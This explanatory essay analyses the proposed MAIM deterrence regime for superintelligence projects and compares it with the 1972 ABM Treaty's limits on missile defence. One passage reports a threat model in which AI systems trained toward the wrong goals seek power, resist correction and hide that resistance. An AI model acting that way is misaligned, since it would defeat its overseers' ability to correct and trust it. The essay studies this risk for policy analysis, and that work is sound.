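# Mutual vulnerability of AI projects and the analogy with the ABM Treaty

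## What does it mean to keep rival AI projects vulnerable on purpose?

Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can seriously harm something the other values and neither can prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position for much of the Cold War, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 they limited the defences that might have ended that vulnerability. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. It was written by three Americans, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI). They describe a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this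 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in allusion to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

Hendrycks announced the paper in a forum post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. According to one reader's summary on the forum, the paper proposes that the United States and China "deliberately leave themselves open to the sabotage" of their most advanced AI systems. Security specialists mostly recommend the opposite. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, urges the United States to commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, against anyone who attacks its AI infrastructure. The case for leaving a project exposed depends on what the project consists of and what other states have to fear from it.

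### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build a model more capable than any that exists. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. The weights start as random numbers. During a training run, which takes weeks or months for the largest models, many thousands of specialised chips process text, images and practice problems and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the answers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays an estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations in 2025. Running that many chips requires data centers, which are warehouse-sized buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling.

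MAIM relies on sabotage, which covers any deliberate act by a state to degrade or disable a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a missile strike. A spy who steals a model's weights gives a rival the model but leaves the owner's copy intact. A saboteur can delay the owner's project without obtaining anything, by spoiling a training run or putting a data center out of action.

The three authors worry about projects that aim at superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks contrasted it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one common definition only matches a typical person at intellectual work. The word is now also used more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump adopted "super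 intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Nobody has yet built a superintelligence in the stricter sense.

They think the most likely route to it is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks gave a rough example in the interview. Suppose a company with about 200 researchers trains an AI that does research as well as the best of them. It could run 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed, which would multiply its research labour by 50,000. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments also need chips, and the supply of chips would not grow at the same rate. Still, a lead of a few months at the start could become a very large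 one by the end, and this possibility turns an ordinary commercial race into a security problem.

### Why a rival's success would alarm a state

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone, including itself, if it loses control. Rivals have reason to object in both cases.

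Nuclear powers deter one another because each has a secure second strike, meaning retaliatory forces that would survive an enemy's first attack. Hendrycks's examples of what superintelligent research might produce would all threaten those forces: sensors that find submarines under the ocean, means of tracking mobile launchers, and a missile defence able to stop whatever survived a first strike. A state with such tools might gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. It adds that the state must reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

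That requirement is hard to meet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them. But the fear does not depend on any one weapon. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put more weight on the pace of invention. They argue that the state with far better AI would develop and field breakthroughs faster than anyone could answer them. They also write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

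Losing control of an AI system is a separate danger, which arises from how such systems are trained. Rendall and his co-authors explain that training rewards a system for doing what its trainers want, but why it does so remains largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training and then lead to different behaviour afterwards. Since power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, a system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction and hide its resistance. Even without being hostile, it could harm people by consuming resources they need. How likely this is remains in dispute. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. The damage would not stop at national borders, so Hendrycks and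 Khoja expect even the allies of a state that began an intelligence recursion to be gravely concerned.

The two-part argument is useful because a government can reject one part and still reach the same conclusion. A leader who dismisses the idea of runaway machines may still fear an American or Chinese monopoly on superintelligence. But the argument works only if leaders believe that superintelligence is possible and that someone might soon have it.

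### The argument in steps

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in continuous prose, but their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. A large lead in advanced AI threatens the survival of the states that lack it.
2. Those states can sabotage the leading project before it yields superintelligence.
3. Each side knows this about itself and about the other.
4. Therefore no state makes an open bid for dominance, because the bid would bring on the sabotage that defeats it.

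In the summary that Hendrycks posted, the outcome is a condition in which "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly".

Hendrycks and Khoja rely mostly on physical and commercial facts to argue that rivals can sabotage the leader. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers that are hard to put underground because they are so large and produce so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money and set it back against its competitors. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objected that cyberattacks seldom disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that dozens of major data center campuses exist. If that is right, milder sabotage would only delay a determined project, and a rival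 that wanted to stop it would have to consider something more violent.

The authors call that rival's options an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage that degrades a project without an open confrontation, overt cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers, which the authors think states will probably not need. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. The authors want rivals to discuss these rungs in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

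The premise about what each side knows currently has the least support. A threat deters leaders only if they are aware of it. In the March 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks conceded that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that the paper's ideas had probably not yet come to Beijing's attention. The evidence since then is mixed. In September 2026, President Trump rejected warnings that AI could lead to human extinction and put staying ahead of China first, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). The following month, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they suspect that policymakers without concrete evidence will dismiss the whole idea as science fiction.

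In November, Trump came out of a meeting with Xi Jinping saying that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, had published a warning that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, though, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a change in policy. The blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but superintelligence much less so. The two governments are thus closer to the beliefs that MAIM requires than they were in early 2025, but neither has said publicly that it would sabotage a rival's project or that it expects a rival to sabotage its own.

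The comparison with MAD can mislead. Under MAD, a state refrains from attacking because the victim would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project because of what the project might become. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption. The more usual strategic term is preventive attack, which means attacking to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, before any attack by that rival is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude from this difference between MAD and MAIM that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if its owner never learns who the saboteur was, whereas a threat of retaliation fails if the victim cannot tell who struck.

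### From an existing weakness to a policy

AI projects are vulnerable by default because they need large buildings full of hot chips, and no government has to do anything to make them so. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM in their summary as "a potentially stable deterrence regime, but maintaining it could require care". States could end it, most obviously by hardening their projects through burial, dispersal, air defence, strong computer security or anything else that makes sabotage difficult, so the three ask states to hold back. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed mutual inspection for the sake of stability, as a precedent for openness between rivals. The ABM Treaty is a closer parallel for restraint in defence, since two hostile superpowers accepted limits on their own missile defences on the theory that these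 could upset the balance as badly as a new weapon.

The same reasoning applies to AI, because a state that hardens its project removes its rivals' means of stopping it and leaves them to guess what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a government that ignored demands for transparency and hardened its project would confirm its belligerent intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who are not in the MAIM camp, make a related point in *Against racing to AGI*. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. On this view, some exposure to milder forms of sabotage protects everyone from missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja sum up the aim as keeping rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other", and the wider list of measures includes inspecting data centers and building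 them far from cities.

Mutual vulnerability under the ABM Treaty left each superpower able to strike back after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it would leave each side able to act first, against an AI project that had not yet harmed anyone. Someone who considers the treaty a success therefore still needs a separate reason to accept MAIM.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims, and a reader can accept either without the other. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls them "descriptive MAIM", the claim that states will behave this way, and "normative MAIM", the claim that they should preserve their mutual vulnerability and make it more stable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* defends both and that its critics have sometimes confused them.

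Even the descriptive claim changes a little from one statement to the next. The paper's summary has the world "already approaching" the standoff. The popular version, Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is more cautious: "we expect it will become the default regime". Delaney tries to put a number on it, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about 70% to the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives about 60% to China acting on that fear, and if China does act, about 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplied together,

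0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or one chance in four.

These are one analyst's judgements, and they do not measure exactly what the paper predicts. Delaney counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American development by at least six months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ideal case, a threat so credible that nobody has to carry it out, would fail this test. His figure is better read as the chance that a struggle over sabotage takes place and slows AI down, but even allowing for this difference, 25% is far too low to make that the default outcome.

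Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not interrupt. Which policy looks best depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with the other side. Because some of these are value judgments, two people could agree on every probability and still give opposite advice. Someone who prefers the standoff to a race would build data centers in remote places and would not pursue Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting AI models, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Someone who prefers the race would harden data centers early and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

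A second commenter on Hendrycks's post complained that the paper mixes the two claims, presenting what it wants as "inevitable to happen" while also arguing that it is a good idea. The complaint has some merit, because if states were certain to keep one another's projects vulnerable whatever anyone advised, nobody would need to ask them to refrain from hardening. The paper's answer is that the impulse to sabotage will arise in any case and that policy can only decide how orderly it is. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. But that answer explains the threat of sabotage better than it explains why states would stay exposed to it. Rivals may well threaten each other's projects without any encouragement, but a government would have to choose to leave its own project vulnerable, against the ordinary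 instinct to protect what it has built.

Keeping AI projects vulnerable is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify more reliably. The original paper allows for a later intelligence recursion in a controlled setting, with long preparation and close oversight. Hendrycks suggested in the interview that other states might tolerate one if it were multilateral or if the benefits were clearly shared. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, was of unlimited duration.

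## How did the ABM Treaty keep two rivals vulnerable, and why did they accept it?

Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) left nearly all of their territory undefended against each other's long-range missiles from 1972 to 2002. The usual explanation, from nuclear strategy, is that a country that cannot shield itself from retaliation has no reason to start a nuclear war. Historians who have read the records of the negotiations give at least as much weight to budgets, the US Senate and American hopes of gaining an advantage over Moscow.

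### How a shield can help the side that attacks

Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, set out the official reasoning in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (McNamara, 1967), given to editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He explained that "first strike" can loosely mean any attack by the side that uses nuclear weapons first, but strategists usually mean an attack that destroys the victim's means of retaliation. A secure second strike protects against such an attack. For McNamara, this meant that American forces had to be able to absorb a full surprise attack and still damage the Soviet Union so badly that it could not go on as a modern society. He called this ability assured destruction. When both sides have it, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

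By McNamara's count, the forces behind this claim included 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missiles on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea, and about 600 bombers. The part of this force on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he reckoned that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The United States kept the surplus deliberately, so that enough weapons would be left after a Soviet attack.

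Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. It is high under MAD but weakens when either side's weapons are vulnerable to attack. A government that expects to lose its missiles has reason to fire them while it still can, and its rival, knowing this, has reason to fire even sooner. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), Thomas Schelling and other early arms control theorists concluded that treaties should restrict whatever might let a country limit the damage to itself in a nuclear war. That meant both large, accurate missiles that could destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground and defences that could shoot down any that survived.

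Simple arithmetic brings out the trouble with a partial defence. Suppose that each of two rivals has 1,000 warheads and that a first strike by either would leave the other with 100. One of them now builds 100 interceptors, each of which goes after a different warhead and has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If W warheads arrive, and W is at least 100, the number that get through is on average

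W − (0.8 × 100) = W − 80.

| Who fires first | Warheads arriving at the shield | Stopped | Getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side with the shield | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The side without it | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |

The same shield stops 80 percent of a weakened retaliation but only 8 percent of a full attack, so it helps a country that strikes first far more than one that waits to be attacked. Without the shield, striking was already better than being struck, but an attacker had to expect 100 warheads in return, enough to ruin any country. With the shield, the attacker can expect 20, which a leader who thinks war is coming anyway might accept. The rival's leaders can make the same calculation, so in a crisis they have to consider firing before they lose their weapons.

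The example depends heavily on the assumption that a first strike would destroy nine in ten warheads. If 500 survived, most of them on submarines, the shield would let 420 through, and the attacker would suffer about as large a strike as McNamara thought would destroy the Soviet Union. Interceptors therefore make an already effective first strike more tempting, but they can't make one effective on their own.

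The rival can also respond by building more warheads. For 100 to get through again, 180 have to survive the first strike, and if only one in ten survives, that takes a force of 1,800. The rival therefore has to add 800 warheads to offset 100 interceptors. (Eighty more would be enough if it could hide them all at sea.) The country with the shield then faces as much retaliation as before, and if its rival fires first, 1,720 warheads land instead of 1,000.

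McNamara called this the action-reaction phenomenon. He argued in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that Moscow would have to answer an American defence with more missiles, so the defence would not meaningfully reduce either the risk of an attack or the damage from one. He had come to this view late. In *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), the arms control expert Michael Krepon quotes him advising President Kennedy in 1962 to double the estimate of the nuclear forces the country required and buy that amount.

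### From Kosygin's objection to Nixon's signature

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, was scornful when British ministers raised the subject in London in February 1967. He called the attitude of President Johnson and McNamara "obscurantism and misanthropy", according to American notes of the British record (National Security Archive, *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs*, 1967). He thought they wanted to forgo defences because missiles cost less, and he asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". If all countries perfected their defences, he argued, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace.

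Yet Kosygin granted that defences on one side prompt the other to build new missiles, and he said he did not want to develop them, because they were very costly. He also predicted that if governments gave up missile defence, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons.

Johnson and McNamara made their own attempt that June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had put the case for limiting missile defence to Soviet leaders. McNamara explained it over lunch to Kosygin, whom a National Security Archive (2021) photo caption describes as "bemused". According to the official record by Read (1967), *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the root of the trouble and that he would discuss defences only as part of the whole arms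 race. McNamara answered that he wanted limits on both. Kosygin was still shocked by the remark about cheapness, and he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War went on.

In his San Francisco speech three months later, McNamara contradicted himself. He warned that a heavy American defence would give the Soviets a strong motive to build enough missiles to cancel it, then announced that the United States would build a light one against China (University of Toronto, *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, 1967). A newspaper report of the time, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, put its cost at $5 billion. China had only a rudimentary arsenal, and domestic politics better explains the decision. Maurer writes that Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive arms race but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. The administration also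 had the Soviet Union in mind. Six weeks before the speech, Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, reminded Johnson that the system would also protect Minuteman missiles "to a significant degree" from a Soviet attack. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, told Time that he approved of a thin defence because it might lead to negotiations.

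The administration named the system Sentinel, and the Army planned to put its nuclear-armed interceptors near big cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Residents did not want nuclear weapons in their suburbs, some prominent scientists told them the system would not work, and by early 1969 the protests had reached Congress. Hubert Humphrey, who had been Johnson's vice president, also opposed deployment. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* records his warning that it would force another round of arms building. Some of the loudest opponents were thus the people Sentinel was supposed to protect, though many of them objected to living beside it and had no view on McNamara's theory.

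In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which moved the interceptors away from cities and gave priority to protecting missile silos. The full plan had a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 over funding the first two, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow that would have 64 nuclear-armed interceptors. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November, with the Moscow system still unfinished and Safeguard only narrowly supported in Congress.

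Maurer's account of what followed centres on Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard. They believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better defence than anything the Soviets could build. After the Senate vote they lost hope of getting a dozen sites and began to favour a treaty that would hold Moscow to whatever Congress would allow at home. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, or none, and the Soviets immediately accepted the idea of a low limit. Then senators showed some interest in paying for more sites around missile silos, and the Pentagon tried to withdraw the offer. It asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while the Soviets kept only their site at Moscow. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national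 security adviser, judged that Moscow would never sign an unequal treaty. The treaty that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972 set the same limits for both sides.

### What the two sides promised

Article I of the ABM Treaty barred each side from deploying a defence of its national territory or providing a base for one (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972). Article III made two exceptions, letting each side defend its capital and one field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The negotiators also agreed that the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). According to the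 Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, this kept either side from joining its sites into a regional shield. The Americans chose the missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota. In a July 1974 protocol, the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. Each kept its existing site, with the right to switch once.

A hundred interceptors can stop at most a hundred warheads. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 warheads on multiple-warhead missiles alone by 1977, so Moscow's permitted defence could not have changed the outcome of a war. Congress decided that the American site at Grand Forks was not worth its upkeep and voted to close it in 1975, the year it opened. The Moscow system stayed in service.

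Radars worried the negotiators more than interceptors did. A government can build interceptors fairly quickly and hide them, but they are useless without large radars to track incoming warheads. Those radars take years to build in full view of satellites, so a side that wanted to break out of the treaty would have to start with them. In Article VI the two governments agreed to put any new early-warning radar on the edge of their own territory, facing outward, where it could warn of an attack but would be badly placed to direct a defence of the interior. For other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once, they capped average power multiplied by antenna area at three million watt-square metres. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt, which later caused trouble.

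Other clauses kept either side from getting around the numerical limits. Article V banned both from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The two sides also gave up launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. They agreed not to give ordinary air-defence missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles, and not to transfer ABM systems to allies.

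Each government checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, and neither let the other's inspectors in. In Article XII, each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. For questions the sensors could not settle, the two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides could raise suspicions, exchange information and discuss amendments. The commission could not impose penalties.

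The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either side leave on six months' notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Maurer writes that Soviet negotiators and the Americans who most wanted the treaty thought the clause unnecessary, but the Pentagon and Nixon's security staff insisted on it. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, also put on record that the United States might have grounds to leave if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. The United States stayed in the treaty even though they reached no such agreement in that time.

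Under the ABM Treaty, both sides could still protect their weapons, whereas MAIM would leave AI projects exposed. Both kept hardening silos and hiding submarines, and the treaty even let each side put interceptors around a missile field.

### Star Wars, a Siberian radar and the American withdrawal

President Reagan challenged the bargain in March 1983, when he called for research into defences that might make nuclear missiles useless. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press nicknamed Star Wars, included weapons in space. Reagan had concluded from an intelligence briefing that the Soviets were seeking military superiority in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*.

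Article V plainly banned developing or testing space-based defences, so Reagan's officials relied on one of the treaty's agreed statements. It provided that if defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them. The officials took this to mean they could test such devices in the meantime. Critics answered that Article V covered space weapons of every kind. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed very deep cuts in nuclear arms but failed to agree, largely because Gorbachev wanted to keep SDI in the laboratory. But the technology was too immature for the legal dispute to matter much, and the treaty outlasted Reagan's presidency.

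Some people around Reagan thought signing the ABM Treaty had been the original error. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a book on the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, describes their complaint that in 1972 Nixon and Kissinger had given up the ability to build a national missile defence while letting the Soviets cheat.

They had a good example of cheating. In 1983 American satellites spotted a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. An early-warning radar in that position broke Article VI. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the exemption allowed. The Americans did not believe them, and years of complaints in the consultative commission settled nothing. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, did not admit the violation until 1989, when the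 Soviets agreed to take the radar down. Its builders had probably wanted to avoid the cost of a site in the far north and were not preparing a national defence. Such a large radar took long enough to build that satellites could find it before it was finished, but the commission could not make the Soviets admit that it broke the treaty.

By then the US government had little interest in repairing the treaty either. It instructed its delegates to the 1988 review conference to accept no new constraints and to keep the meeting to a week at most, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

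The treaty outlasted the Cold War by a decade. During the 1990s, interceptor technology improved and American officials grew worried about small missile arsenals in countries such as North Korea. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to permit a limited defence, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, as Article XV allowed, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* reports that builders broke ground a few days later on a missile defence site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited.

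### Principle, price or advantage?

Some officials came to see their own country's vulnerability as a good thing, but people who cite the treaty as a model usually assume that both governments did. Smith and William Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, thought that any deployment of missile defences would upset the balance with Moscow, and they wanted to ban such defences as soon as possible. Nixon borrowed their language when he told Congress that the agreements reduced "the causes of fear". The treaty's preamble contains some of the same reasoning, connecting limits on defence with a slower arms race and a lower risk of war, but it does not mention vulnerability.

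Nixon privately doubted the case for mutual vulnerability. According to Cameron, he said a few weeks before the signing, "No president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn." He feared that if American cities were open to attack, allies would stop believing that the United States would fight a nuclear war for them. He signed the treaty because the Soviets were building missiles quickly and Congress would not pay for a response.

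Moscow's reasons are harder to establish because historians have few Soviet documents. Kosygin's remarks in 1967 suggest that he understood the action-reaction argument and disliked it, but three years later his government accepted low limits almost immediately. By Cameron's account, the Soviets most wanted to restrict American defences, which used more advanced technology. They could have wanted this without believing that their own cities ought to be defenceless.

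The ABM Treaty is poor evidence that hostile governments can be brought to value their own vulnerability, but it suggests that they do not have to value it to accept limits. Two rivals can sign the same limit for different reasons, so advocates of MAIM would not need to persuade Beijing and Washington to accept a common theory before asking them for restraint.

Money and domestic politics explain more of the American decision. Cameron's *The Double Game*, which draws on declassified conversations between three presidents and their advisers (Carnegie Endowment, 2018), stresses the public revolt against the Vietnam War. The revolt spread to military programmes in general, and missile defence was an early target because it was expensive and might not work. By late 1970 Nixon had made little progress in Vietnam or with China and needed a success somewhere, so the White House sped up the arms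 talks. The tied Senate vote and the closing of Grand Forks fit this account well. By 1976 the United States had fewer defences than the treaty allowed, although maintaining a balance with the Soviet Union did not require it to go below the limit.

On this reading, the treaty mostly confirmed a restraint that American voters and senators had already imposed. The precedent then applies only to defences that are costly, unpopular and of doubtful effectiveness. Anyone who applies it to AI has to show that protecting a data center would meet as much political opposition as putting nuclear-armed interceptors in a Boston suburb.

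Maurer gives more weight to competition. In his account, Laird and Packard thought the United States would be better than the Soviets at missile defence, which they did not consider dangerous, and they wanted to hold the Soviets back until Congress changed its mind. They kept the right to run a site and to test at agreed ranges, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify. They also kept research legal and were responsible for the exit clause. The treaty gave supporters like Smith immediate limits while leaving the Pentagon a chance to pursue missile defence later. Maurer therefore regards the withdrawal of 2002 as a natural outcome of the treaty, whereas Smith's successors saw it as a betrayal. In a later study for NPEC, a Washington policy group, Maurer advises American negotiators never to limit a technology in which they have a decisive advantage. The Pentagon believed it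 was doing exactly that in 1972, and only the Senate's opposition to missile defence can explain why it agreed.

Competition also moved to areas the treaty did not cover. An Interim Agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both sides used this gap to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets. The Wilson Center paper *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* concludes that the Interim Agreement spurred the arms race. General Nikolai Detinov, who had a key part in Soviet arms control, said that the ABM Treaty freed resources for the next generation of MIRVed missiles, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). The institute's article is hostile to the treaty, but Detinov's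 account agrees with what Kosygin told the British in 1967 about where the savings would go.

The treaty did not necessarily fail, because an open contest in defences might have produced even more warheads, as in the example of the 100 interceptors. But limits on defence did not help curb the race in offence in the 1970s, as the preamble had promised. A government that agrees to leave one thing undefended should expect its rival to spend the money elsewhere.

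In *The Revolution that Failed*, the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green goes furthest in rejecting the standard story. He finds it bizarre that the two powers competed so hard in the 1970s while they were negotiating. He argues that American leaders competed because they never trusted MAD to last. Small technical changes could make either side unsure that its retaliation would work, and the Americans saw an advantage in making the Soviets unsure. So they used arms control to cap numbers, where the Soviets could outbuild them, and pushed the race towards technology, where the United States was ahead.

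Reviewers admired Green's archival work but disagreed about the conclusion. In *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), Charles Glaser, one of the scholars Green criticises, grants that Soviet missile submarines were easier to find than outsiders knew at the time. But he points out that even by Green's evidence MAD held throughout the Cold War, because whenever one kind of weapon became vulnerable, others remained safe. Fiona Cunningham notes that China kept a small force for retaliation only and never tried to match the superpowers, so the desire to compete may have been unique to those two countries. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, complains that Green attacks a straw man.

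If Glaser is right that both sides could always preserve their ability to retaliate, the treaty mainly saved money and reduced anxiety. Without it, each side would probably have built enough missiles to overwhelm the other's interceptors, leaving cities just as exposed at greater expense. If Green is right, a few years of technical progress might have ended mutual vulnerability, and limiting defences addressed only one of the threats to it. Better sensors and more accurate missiles also threatened it, and neither government gave those up in 1972.

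## What would AI rivals have to leave undefended?

Under the ABM Treaty, each superpower gave up one kind of defence but could still protect its forces in other ways. A similar AI agreement would go further, because it would restrict the ordinary precautions that owners take to protect expensive data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not draft such an agreement, so its terms have to be pieced together from scattered remarks by supporters and critics of MAIM.

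A reader who supports the idea gives one of the fuller answers in a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney. The reader says that AI projects may not always need so many chips in one place or have such poor security. If that changes, states that value the standoff would have to deliberately maintain a vulnerability that is now accidental. They could keep their chips concentrated, tell one another how many they have and what the chips are doing, and refrain from hardening their projects against attack. The reader thinks one state could impose some of this alone, for instance by threatening to sabotage any large data center that a rival tries to build underground, but that the rest would need both sides' consent.

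Other contributors to the debate have suggested further restraints, or ones that follow from the same logic:

| What each side would give up | What this leaves a rival able to do | Nearest term of the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Air and missile defences around data centers | Strike them from the air | The cap of 100 interceptors per site |
| Concealing data centers | Find them | The promise not to hide things from satellites |
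| Spreading a project over many sites so that it survives attack | Stop it by hitting a few | The ban on mobile launchers, loosely |
| Burying large data centers | Strike them from the air | None; both sides could harden their silos |
| Computer security that can stop a superpower | Spy on a project and sabotage it covertly | None |
| Threats of all-out retaliation for sabotage | Attack without risking a wider war | None; both sides relied on such threats |

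A more ambitious agreement might add shared off-switches, meaning hardware that would let each government halt the other's largest training runs without having to break in.

The precedent covers only about half of this list. The 1972 rules on burial and retaliation were the opposite of those listed here, and the negotiators had no reason to discuss computer security.

### Burial costs more time than money

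*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that burying frontier data centers is impractical. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and total costs would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. If a surface site takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. A state that believes a lead of a few months could decide the race can hardly wait that long.

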